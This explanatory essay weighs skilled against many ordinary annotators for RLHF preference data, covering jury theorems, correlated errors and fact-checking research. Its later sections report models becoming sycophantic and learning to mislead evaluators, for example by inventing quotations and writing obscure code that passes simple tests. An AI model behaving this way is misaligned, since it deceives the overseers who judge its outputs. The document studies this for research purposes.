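# Quality versus quantity in human judgement data for AI alignment

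## What human judgement data is and why its quality is disputed

Human judgement data records the answers people gave when a developer or researcher asked them to label, rate or compare items. Developers use it to train AI systems toward outputs that people marked as good, and to test systems by comparing their answers with people's answers. Annotators (also called labellers, raters or judges) provide these judgements. Many have been crowdworkers, people recruited online in large numbers, with little screening, to do small labelling tasks for pay.

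A developer with a fixed budget can buy many labels from ordinary annotators or far fewer from people who are unusually good at the task. Even a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks, according to Lambert (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main training method that uses such data. The better choice depends on what the labels are for and what kind of mistakes annotators make, and people who build and study these systems disagree about both.

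### How a label becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method in Lambert's title, has three steps. Developers first train a language model, a program that generates text, to respond to users' questions. Next, they show annotators pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer each annotator prefers, and use these preference labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

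Annotators never see most of the text that a reward model later scores. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, described how developers at the time pooled the choices of many crowdworkers, fitted a reward model to the pool, and used it to rate any piece of text. A mistake that is common in the labels can therefore affect the scores of much more text than the pairs the annotators mislabelled.

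The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Give answer A the score s_A and answer B the score s_B. The probability that an annotator prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator picks A. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a difference of 3 it is about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it.

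Fitting reverses this calculation, starting from the annotators' choices and looking for the scores that make those choices most probable. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when she chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. For a single pair on which 73 of 100 annotators chose A, the best-fitting difference in scores is almost exactly 1.

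The formula has no term for truth. If 73 people in 100 prefer a false answer, it gets the higher score, by the same margin as a true answer would. Lambert similarly points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often better than the other without being correct.

Developers don't need annotators for some questions. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, or whether a piece of code runs as it should, and developers now train models directly on such checks. They also use AI systems to produce many of the preference labels, though according to Lambert nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models. When a question has no automatic check, someone still has to say what the right answer is. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists evaluating answers against the truth as a likely bottleneck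 for tools that help people judge what to believe, once AI systems do more of the other research work.

### Taste, values and truth

A preference label can record quite different things, one of which is taste. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results. A reader can prefer either poem without being mistaken. He contrasts this with asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer.

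A label can also record a value judgement, such as whether a chatbot that explains a medicine should also explain how people misuse it. People give reasons on both sides, some better than others, but no document or experiment settles the question, so the developer has to decide whose view counts. An epistemic judgement is about what is true or how well evidence supports a conclusion, and an annotator can get it wrong whatever she prefers.

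Whom a developer should hire as annotators depends on why their judgements matter. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives three possible reasons. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the developer should pick people who reproduce the designers' verdicts. They may provide evidence, either about a fact, which calls for people who know the subject, or about what a community thinks, which calls for something like a poll. Or they may have some authority over the system because they represent the population, which on Coyne's account requires a random and representative group.

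The case for skilled annotators applies only to the part of this scheme that concerns evidence about facts, because being good at weighing evidence doesn't give anyone more right to decide how blunt a chatbot should be.

In practice, annotators are often just asked "which answer is better?", which combines all of this into one judgement. For example, a user writes that she has had a cold for four days, her mucus has turned green, and she thinks she needs antibiotics. Answer A is warm. It congratulates her on noticing, but wrongly says that green mucus means a bacterial infection has set in and that a short course of antibiotics will clear it. Answer B is accurate, though rather flat in tone. It explains that the colour comes from white blood cells and also appears in ordinary viral colds, and that antibiotics do nothing against a virus. It then lists the symptoms that should send her to a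 doctor.

Four annotators see the pair. One picks A for its tone. Another picks A because he thinks medical advice should start from what the patient has observed. A third picks A because she believes that green mucus means bacteria. The fourth knows that this is false and picks B. The dataset records three votes for A and one for B, but not the annotators' reasons, and a Bradley-Terry fit scores the false answer about 1.1 higher. Training a language model on scores like these pushes it toward telling worried people that they are right. Lambert lists this tendency, called sycophancy, among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models.

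Only one of the three votes for A was a mistake about medicine. Hiring doctors would probably correct that vote, but it might not correct the other two. A doctor asked which answer is "better" may also like the warm one, so the developer has to ask for a medical judgement to benefit from the doctor's skill.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators given the same question may interpret it differently. One may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something the user can act on. Repeating the question will not reveal this, because each annotator can be consistent over time. Ghafouri and colleagues also suspect that some labels express no opinion, because people asked for a rating will give one whether or not they have a view. In their experiments, dropping the most inconsistent annotators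 reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The "human judgement" in such a dataset therefore depends heavily on which annotators are kept, though this does not establish that the remaining annotators were right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels are much more trustworthy where one answer is clearly better than the other.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which deals with how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, reports a smaller result that supports this. Researchers showed annotators the same pair of answers in two sessions, and in 68.0% of 75 comparisons the annotator favoured the same answer both times. The figure was 73.9% when the annotator had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when she had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a change of preference is not an error, but the result suggests that a single label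 is less reliable than it appears in a dataset that records only which answer won.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting the question, so that annotators judge each dimension of an answer separately and the developer chooses the annotators, the wording and the way of combining labels to suit that dimension. The labelling system behind *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) already does something similar. Annotators get retrieved reference notes along with the answers, score each answer by itself for factual grounding, safety and format, and only then say which answer they prefer overall. For the green-mucus pair, this procedure would let the third annotator record her belief that Answer A is accurate, but that belief would still be wrong. The rest of the problem concerns annotators who, like her, are mistaken.

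### Who should answer the factual part

Coyne compares two early projects, both from 2022, that selected annotators differently. For InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI screened applicants and counted it against them if they agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time. Anthropic, working on a similar assistant, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. It hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as cost-effective as a smaller dataset with more checking.

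That was a hope about quantity. OpenAI's screening did not quite select for quality in the sense at issue here, because it measured agreement, meaning how often people give the same label, rather than how often they are right. An annotator who matches the researchers nine times in ten is no more reliable than the researchers on those nine labels. If the person writing the screening test wrongly believes that green mucus calls for antibiotics, the test will reject an applicant who knows that it does not.

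The market has since moved toward specialists. Pota's *Expertise as Proxy*, which draws on interviews with expert labellers, reports that model developers and labour platforms define an expert as someone with a Master's degree or a PhD in the relevant field. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposed training models on feedback from superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events), policy analysts and AI strategy researchers. Part of the motivation is that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. Ordinary preference labels come closer to measuring persuasion alone.

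Two invented cases illustrate these ideas. In the first, a politician says that violent crime in her city has doubled since her opponent took office, and an annotator has to judge whether this is true, false or misleading. Police figures do show twice as many recorded offences, but the police changed their counting rules halfway through the period, and a survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime shows no change. An annotator who checks only the police figures will mark the claim true. To avoid this, she has to suspect that there is more to find and keep looking.

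In the other case, the annotator has to say how well a study published in a journal supports its conclusion that a meditation course reduces anxiety. Two hundred people who signed up for the course reported less anxiety after eight weeks than two hundred who had not signed up. This supports the conclusion poorly, because the researchers did not assign participants to the groups at random, and people who sign up for such a course differ from people who do not, in motivation and probably in much else. Looking things up is less help here, because every number in the paper may be accurate. A reader who has never learned to look for random assignment will not notice that it is missing.

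In both cases, the central question has an answer that an annotator can get wrong. Values still affect borderline judgements, such as how misleading a claim must be before it deserves the label.

### The argument for skilled annotators

The case for spending the budget on a few skilled people can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. On some tasks ordinary annotators share errors that more labels do not remove.
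2. Some people err much less on those tasks.
3. Developers can identify these people.
4. A small amount of their data is enough to be useful.

If all four hold for a task, a developer should hire skilled annotators for it. The argument applies to each task separately, so it could succeed for the meditation study but fail for the crime claim.

The premise about shared errors depends on the difference between independent mistakes, which tend to cancel when labels are combined, and mistakes that many people make in the same direction. Collecting more labels for each claim tests the premise directly. Suppose single crowdworkers often misjudge claims like the one about crime, but the majority among fifty of them nearly always matches the verdict of a thorough investigation. Then the errors were mostly independent, the premise is false for that task, and the developer should simply buy more labels.

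The claim that some people make far fewer errors would be wrong if the differences between annotators were due to luck, in which case those who did best on one batch of claims would do no better than average on the next. It would also be wrong if the differences were due to time spent. Perhaps the people who catch the change in counting rules spent an hour on the claim instead of a minute, and anyone given an hour and the same sources would catch it too. The money should then go to slow judgements, made after research and deliberation, and it would matter little who made them.

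Even if skilled annotators exist, a developer has to find them, and a degree does not measure how accurate someone's judgements are. The premise that developers can identify skilled annotators is false if no affordable sign, such as a degree, a test score or a past record, predicts who will be accurate on new items. Testing can also be circular. The natural way to find accurate annotators is to hide items with established answers among the ordinary ones, but someone has to establish those answers first. If that takes a rare skill, the developer needs skilled people before she can test for them.

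The last premise is about price. If an ordinary label costs $1 and a skilled one $50 (both figures are invented), a budget of $10,000 buys 10,000 ordinary labels or 200 skilled ones. The argument justifies buying the skilled labels only if they are more useful than the 10,000 ordinary ones. An experiment could refute this by showing that a system trained on the ordinary labels judges new claims at least as well as one trained on the skilled labels. So could a finding that the benefit is limited to the subject of the labels, for instance that a system trained on 200 expert verdicts about crime statistics gets better only at crime statistics. The premise may also hold for one use of human data and not the other, since 200 reliable verdicts might be far too few to train a system but enough to discover that it cannot tell a sound study from a flawed one.

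## When more labels help and when they do not

How much extra labels on the same item help depends on how the annotators' mistakes are related. The premise that ordinary annotators share errors that more labels do not remove is therefore partly a claim about probability. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the simplest case of how a group's size affects its chance of reaching a correct verdict.

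### Independent mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every member of a group has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. It also assumes that their mistakes are independent, so whether one person is right doesn't affect the probability that another is. Then the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 1.

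If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. The chance that exactly two are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, multiplied by three because any of them could be the one who errs, which makes 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With nine such annotators the figure is 90%, and with twenty-five it is 98%.

If each annotator is right less than half the time, the same arithmetic means that adding annotators makes the majority less accurate. When each is right 45% of the time, a majority vote of nine annotators is right 38% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 16%. Adding annotators makes the majority more likely to choose whichever answer the typical annotator favours, whether or not it is correct.

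The condition is weaker when annotators choose among more than two labels, such as "true", "false" and "misleading". In *Jury Theorems*, another survey of this mathematics, Dietrich and Spiekermann report that a very large group still finds the correct option if each person is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. If each annotator has a 40% chance of picking the right label and a 30% chance of picking each of the two wrong ones, the most popular label in a large enough group will almost certainly be the right one.

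### What cheap labels do well

The theorem is a strong argument for quantity on tasks where mistakes are independent. Rion Snow and colleagues tested this in *Cheap and Fast – But Is It Good?* (2008) by collecting several labels per item from Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers on five language tasks that experts had already labelled. On one task, rating how strongly a headline expresses emotions such as fear or joy, the average of a handful of crowdworkers' ratings was as good as an expert's rating. A fluent speaker who pays attention can do most of these tasks, so many of the mistakes probably came from haste, and hasty mistakes by different people are mostly independent.

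Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis asked in *Get Another Label?* (also 2008) whether a developer should buy several labels for the same item or spend the money on labelling new items once. If annotators choose the wrong one of two labels at random with probability e, the correct label's lead over the wrong one is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of labels needed to detect that lead grows roughly with the inverse square of that factor. At an error rate of 30%, the factor is 0.4. A majority of three such annotators has an error rate of about 22%, which gives a factor of 0.57. The square of the second factor is about twice that of the first, so an item with three labels is worth about twice as much as an item with one. If items are free, three labels cost three times as much as one, so it is better to label each item once. Labelling each item three times becomes the better choice once finding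 or writing an item costs more than about one label. Sheng and colleagues reached the same broad conclusion, and found that extra labels generally help more when they go to the items whose answers are most in doubt.

A model can also learn from one label per item, even if the labels are often wrong, because training pools the evidence from many similar items. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Suppose that 73 in 100 careful annotators would prefer answer A to answer B, which is a score difference of about 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. If a random fifth of the labels are reversed, A gets 64% of the votes and the fitted difference falls to 0.57, which is too small but still favours A. Developers can limit the damage further by filtering out suspect labels, training the model to treat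 each label as probably right instead of certain (label smoothing), or using a training penalty that a few bad labels cannot dominate.

Liu and colleagues describe an annotator who either considers an item carefully or labels it effectively at random. They propose detecting the random labellers by checking whether each annotator's labels are consistent. The check suits preferences, for which they designed it and where they assume that no true label exists. On a factual question, however, it would pass a careful annotator who mistakenly believes that green mucus means a bacterial infection, because she would give the same wrong answer every time.

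### Misleading items

Annotators' mistakes may not be independent even if they never meet or see each other's labels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people's judgements have common causes, including shared evidence, concepts, methods, and conditions such as noise or heat. Fifty annotators working alone may all open the same page of police figures, and if those figures mislead one of them, they will probably mislead most of the others.

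The theorem assumes that annotators' mistakes are independent and that each annotator is right more often than wrong, but securing the first assumption tends to undermine the second. If we look only at cases in which all the shared causes are the same, including the evidence and the conditions, the remaining differences between annotators may well be independent. In some of those cases, however, the shared evidence is misleading, and people are right less than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer caught on camera. A juror gets this case right only rarely, for instance when she wasn't paying attention to the footage.

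In a numerical example, three quarters of the items are straightforward, and each annotator is right on them 80% of the time. The remaining quarter are misleading, and each annotator is right on them only 30% of the time. Mistakes are independent within each kind of item. A single annotator is right on 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 67.5% of all items. The table gives the accuracy of larger groups that decide by majority.

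| Annotators per item | Straightforward items | Misleading items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 72.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 74.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 76.1% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |

Adding annotators raises accuracy on the straightforward items and lowers it on the misleading ones. At first the gains outweigh the losses. By eleven annotators, accuracy on the straightforward items has almost no room to improve, and overall accuracy then falls back toward 75%, the share of items that are not misleading.

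The slight decline depends on the numbers in this example. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones if each individual accuracy above 50% is at least as common as the accuracy equally far below it, so that 70% occurs at least as often as 30%, 55% at least as often as 45%, and so on. Here annotators are 30% accurate on a quarter of the items and never 70% accurate, so the condition fails. If they were right 70% of the time on the straightforward items instead of 80%, the condition would hold and accuracy would climb steadily, but only to 75%, because under the theorem accuracy is certain to approach 100% only if no items are misleading.

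One skilled annotator who is right 85% of the time therefore beats a crowd of any size in this example. She might get 90% of the straightforward items and 70% of the misleading ones right. Because she is right more than half the time on both kinds, adding more annotators like her would help. Three of them, deciding by majority, would be right 92.5% of the time.

The result depends on how many items are misleading, meaning that the typical annotator gets them wrong more often than right. If the share is one in twenty instead of one in four, three ordinary annotators already reach 86% and five reach 90%, so hiring the skilled one would be a mistake. The premise about shared errors therefore depends on this share, which differs between tasks. Only experiments, such as comparisons of crowds with fact-checkers, can measure it.

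On misleading items, a skilled annotator does better only if she finds evidence that the others missed, such as the victim survey in the violent-crime case. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion can help a crowd because people who exchange information may each become more accurate, although it is usually thought to harm the crowd's judgement by making votes depend on one another. If the annotator who found the survey tells the others about it, the claim may no longer mislead the group.

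### How many independent annotators a crowd is worth

Statisticians have another way to describe the cost of shared errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources whose errors are related provides as much information as some smaller number of independent sources. For the average of several people's estimates the number is easy to work out. Let v be the variance of one person's error, which measures how widely such errors scatter. The average of n independent estimates has a variance of v/n. If the errors of every two people have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is instead

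(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

To find the number of independent people who would do equally well, set this equal to v/m and solve for m:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, m is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. A thousand people count as 4.98, and no number of people can count as more than five, because m approaches 1/r as more people are added. Ten people already count as 3.6, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 people count as nearly 17.

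In the example with misleading items, the correlation between two annotators' correctness is about 0.21, so a hundred annotators are equivalent to between four and five independent ones. But the formula describes averages, and it can overstate the accuracy of a majority vote. Five independent annotators who are each right 67.5% of the time would produce a correct majority on 80% of items, which the crowd in the table never reaches.

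A developer also can't predict from the correlation whether more labels will work in the end. Suppose that on a different task, annotators are right 95% of the time on half the items and 55% of the time on the other half. The correlation is again 0.21, but annotators are now right more often than not on every item. A majority vote of 101 annotators is therefore right on about 92% of the items, and a large enough crowd would be right on nearly all of them. To tell these tasks apart, a developer needs to know not just the average correlation but whether there are items on which most people are wrong.

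### Weighting annotators without an answer key

A crowd might do better if its more accurate members counted for more. When an annotator who is right 85% of the time has an equal vote with two people who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right on only 77% of items, which is worse than the first annotator alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the best voting rule generally weights people by their accuracy, with a negative weight for anyone who is more often wrong than right. When mistakes are independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the person's accuracy. Someone at 85% gets a weight of 1.73, someone at 70% gets 0.85, and someone who guesses gets zero, so one annotator at 85% outvotes two at 70% but not three.

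The obvious difficulty is that nobody knows how accurate the annotators are until somebody knows the answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way round this in 1979, for cases where several clinicians record facts about the same patient. Their method goes back and forth between estimating the answers and estimating the annotators:

1. Take the majority label for each item as a provisional answer.
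2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional answers, and record her apparent error rates separately for each answer. She may, for instance, mark 95% of the provisionally true claims as true, but only 60% of the provisionally false ones as false.
3. Return to the items and use these error rates to calculate how probable each answer is, given who chose which label. A label from someone with few apparent errors shifts the probability more.
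4. Treat the new probabilities as the provisional answers, estimate the error rates again, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

This works well against careless annotators. Someone who clicks at random agrees with the provisional answers no more often than chance, so after a round or two the method gives her labels almost no weight. If someone has mixed up two buttons, her labels are still useful, because the method counts her "true" as evidence for "false".

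It assumes, however, that the annotators' mistakes are independent once the true answer to an item is fixed. Suppose five people label 100 claims. On 75 ordinary claims, each is right 90% of the time, independently. The other 25 rest on misleading official figures. Four annotators check only those figures and get all 25 wrong, while the fifth looks further and gets all 25 right. Overall, the fifth annotator is right 92.5% of the time, and each of the others 67.5%.

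The majority is wrong on all 25 misleading claims, so the provisional answers are wrong too. Measured against these answers, the fifth annotator appears to be right only about two thirds of the time and the other four more than 90% of the time, when the reverse is true. By the formula above, each of the four now gets a weight of about 2.5 and she gets about 0.7. In the next round, the wrong answers look more certain than they did after a simple vote. The calculation uses only the labels, which look the same whether the four annotators are right or share an error.

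Newer methods based on agreement have the same limit. In *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection*, Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues (2024) had six computer science students judge whether posts about the war in Ukraine repeated known misinformation. The researchers scored each student by how often their labels matched the other students' labels and their own from two weeks earlier. Models trained with more weight on labels from higher-scoring students did better than models trained without the weights. But the test items were those that two students had confidently given the same label, and the researchers treated that label as correct, so a misunderstanding the students shared would have counted as the right answer.

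A developer can use items with known answers to detect errors that annotators share, but only if some of the items are misleading. Annotators who share an error will still do well on a test of straightforward claims.

### Why training makes shared errors worse

So far, the items have not depended on the annotators' labels. When a developer trains a model on those labels, the model's answers shift toward what the annotators approve of, and the share of misleading items can grow.

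A hypothetical model gives three kinds of answer. At first, 60% are correct, and annotators approve 70% of those. Another 30% are obviously wrong, and annotators approve 10% of those. The remaining 10% are wrong but persuasive, and annotators approve 90% of those. After each round of training, the model produces each kind of answer in proportion to its previous share multiplied by its approval rate.

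After one round, 78% of the answers are correct, because the obviously wrong ones have nearly gone, but the share of persuasive wrong answers has grown to 17%. After five rounds only 63% of the answers are correct, and after ten rounds 33%, with persuasive wrong answers making up almost all the rest. The approval rate rises throughout, from 54% at the start to 70% after one round and 83% after ten. A developer who watched only the approval rate would think the model was still improving.

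Random error does much less harm here because training can only exploit mistakes that annotators make predictably. If annotators approved every wrong answer 30% of the time, no kind of wrong answer would have an advantage over correct ones, and after ten rounds nearly all the answers would be correct.

One such mistake is to trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. The researchers also checked 300 answers carefully themselves. Crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative answers, although the researchers found the most there. Crowdworkers marked errors in 2.2% of authoritative answers, 4.3% of answers given without an instruction about tone, and 7.1% of cautious answers.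 The researchers marked errors in 24.6%, 20.3% and 12.5% respectively.

Pooling several annotations for each answer did not prevent this. In a companion experiment, crowdworkers also agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Lack of time may explain part of the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers. Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent less than three minutes on a pair.

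The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing. Their 300 answers also covered five styles of instruction, or about 60 answers each, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% is a difference of only two or three answers. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much too large to be explained by the small sample. Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and annotators' ratings of its overall quality, so a reward model trained on such ratings would tend to favour assertive answers.

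### Models trained to convince annotators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training exploits such weaknesses, using small models that are now old. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five annotators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and compared the annotators' judgements before and after the model's training.

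For the story questions, one reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for the problem, because a pilot study found that annotators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that annotators accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
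|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained, annotators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. Most annotators made more mistakes after the training (71% to 90% of them, depending on the setup).

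The annotators' comments and the models' outputs suggest how this happened. On the story questions, the trained model invented quotations or statistics and kept its arguments consistent, while the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. On the programming task, the trained model's code was harder to read, so annotators fell back on tests, and some faulty programs passed every test they wrote.

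Condorcet's arithmetic can estimate how a majority vote would have performed, assuming that all wrong answers were equally hard to spot and that annotators erred independently. Before training with the first reward in the table, individual annotators rejected 59% of wrong answers, and a majority of nine would have rejected 71%. After training, individual annotators rejected 35%, and a majority of nine would have rejected 17%. Adding annotators would therefore have caught more wrong answers before training but fewer after it, when each annotator was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject it.

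More recent work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that, for about 86–88% of the questions, the model did not have enough text to work out the answer. The reward model never saw the story, only the question, the two options and the argument. It therefore could not reward correct answers as such, and the model being trained had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

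Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one setup, the story questions with general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, which had happened in the original setup. Access to the full story therefore made a large difference, but at least one of the other changes mattered too.

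The original researchers defended their design in a reply published with the LessWrong version of the critique. They said that many developers lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document against every answer. That is realistic for much annotation work, but it means the experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor whoever scores it can consult the evidence. It gives no reliable estimate of how often ordinary training has this effect.

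The critique does not refute all of the original findings. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human annotators or retrain the models that wrote programs. About 30% of the programming problems were cut short, and a tight limit on length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the result. They also accept the general claim that optimising for people's approval rewards misleading them, and say this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback.

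## Judging whether a claim is true

To judge the politician's claim that violent crime has doubled under her opponent, a careful annotator has to work out what the claim means, trace the figure to its source, check that the figure is right, and then ask whether the claim would leave a listener believing something false. People can make mistakes at every step. The mistakes vary from person to person at some steps, but at others nearly everyone makes the same one.

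### Fixing what the claim asserts

"Violent crime" may or may not include threats. "Doubled" could refer to the number of offences or to offences per resident, and the comparison needs a starting date. A careful judge chooses a version that evidence could confirm or refute, for instance that police recorded about twice as many violent offences in the past twelve months as in the twelve months before the opponent's first day. An annotator who skips this step may judge something vaguer, such as whether the opponent has been bad for the city.

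Some claims cannot be checked. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators check 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading stories on Japanese social media. The annotators set aside 9% of the claims as impossible to evaluate. Their guidelines give the example that the Japanese government allocates a "large" budget to scholarships for international students, which nobody can check without an amount. The annotators also judged each claim as of a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions could change over time. In a pilot study for *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* by Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), annotators struggled even to agree on which statements in scientific text were scientific claims worth checking.

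Annotators may also disagree because a claim has several reasonable readings. For *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers turn questions people had typed into a search engine into about 10,000 claims, and judge whether Wikipedia passages supported or refuted them. One claim was "You cannot have a skunk as a pet". According to the passage, people in Britain may keep skunks without a licence. Five of the seven annotators marked the claim as refuted, one marked it as supported, and one chose neither.

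The claim doesn't name a country. If it means that nobody anywhere can have a pet skunk, Britain is a counterexample. If it is about some other country, the passage doesn't settle it. Neither reading is a mistake. The vote for "supported" is harder to defend and may be an error. Glockner and colleagues treat every label as a valid view of the claim, so they keep some errors along with the alternative readings. However, annotators departed from the guidelines in only 3.2% of the tasks the researchers reviewed.

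Several signs suggested which disagreements came from ambiguity. Annotators could flag a passage when they were unsure, and they agreed much less about flagged passages (0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than about the others (0.55). People who reached different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences. On passages where opinions varied, agreement about which sentences mattered was 0.26 among all the annotators, but 0.57 among those who had chosen the same verdict. Agreement was lowest where words were vague or details, such as the country, were missing. Flags catch only some of these cases, because annotators often seem not to notice that a vague claim has a second reading.

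A developer can test whether the claim is ambiguous by rewriting it. If the annotators agree once the claim is explicitly about Britain, their original disagreement was about its meaning. If they still disagree, at least one of them has probably misjudged the evidence. Rewriting will probably also cost less than hiring better annotators, who could reasonably disagree about the original wording too.

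### Tracing the figure to its source

The crime figure may reach the annotator through a news article that quotes a press release that quotes the police. A careful judge traces it to the police's own table. An untrained annotator may stop at the first page that repeats the figure, or count three articles that repeat it as three confirmations, even though all three copied the same press release.

In *Lateral Reading* (2017), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew studied how people judge unfamiliar sources. They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants compared pages from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for pediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples.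 The names sound equally official, and both websites look professional.

Historians and students mostly stayed on each page and read it closely. Features that anyone can fake, such as an official-looking logo or domain name, often swayed them. Fact-checkers glanced at a page, then opened new tabs to find out what others had written about the organisation behind it. They also read down the search results before clicking on any. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable, while many historians thought both sources were reliable and most students preferred the College.

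The groups were small, but the fact-checkers reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time, which suggests that skilled annotators are not just people who take longer. The result also counts against using degrees to select annotators for this step, since the historians had doctorates in a subject that is largely about weighing sources and still did worse than the fact-checkers.

Telling ordinary annotators to search doesn't reliably give them this skill. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which they asked some people to search online before judging recent news articles. Searching made people more likely to believe the false ones. In one experiment, 1,010 people judged a false or misleading article, then searched and judged it again. Of those who had been right at first,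 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed the article changed their answer to "false or misleading". The share who believed the article rose by 7.1 percentage points.

In the last experiment, the researchers recorded people's search results and found that the effect was concentrated among those whose searches returned low-quality sites. Aslett and colleagues explain that publishers of false stories use distinctive phrases and copy one another, so someone who searches for a phrase from the article finds more copies of the story. In the crime case, a search for the politician's own words would mostly bring up people repeating them. A search for how the city's police count violent offences would be more useful, but an annotator would think of it only if she already knew that counting rules matter.

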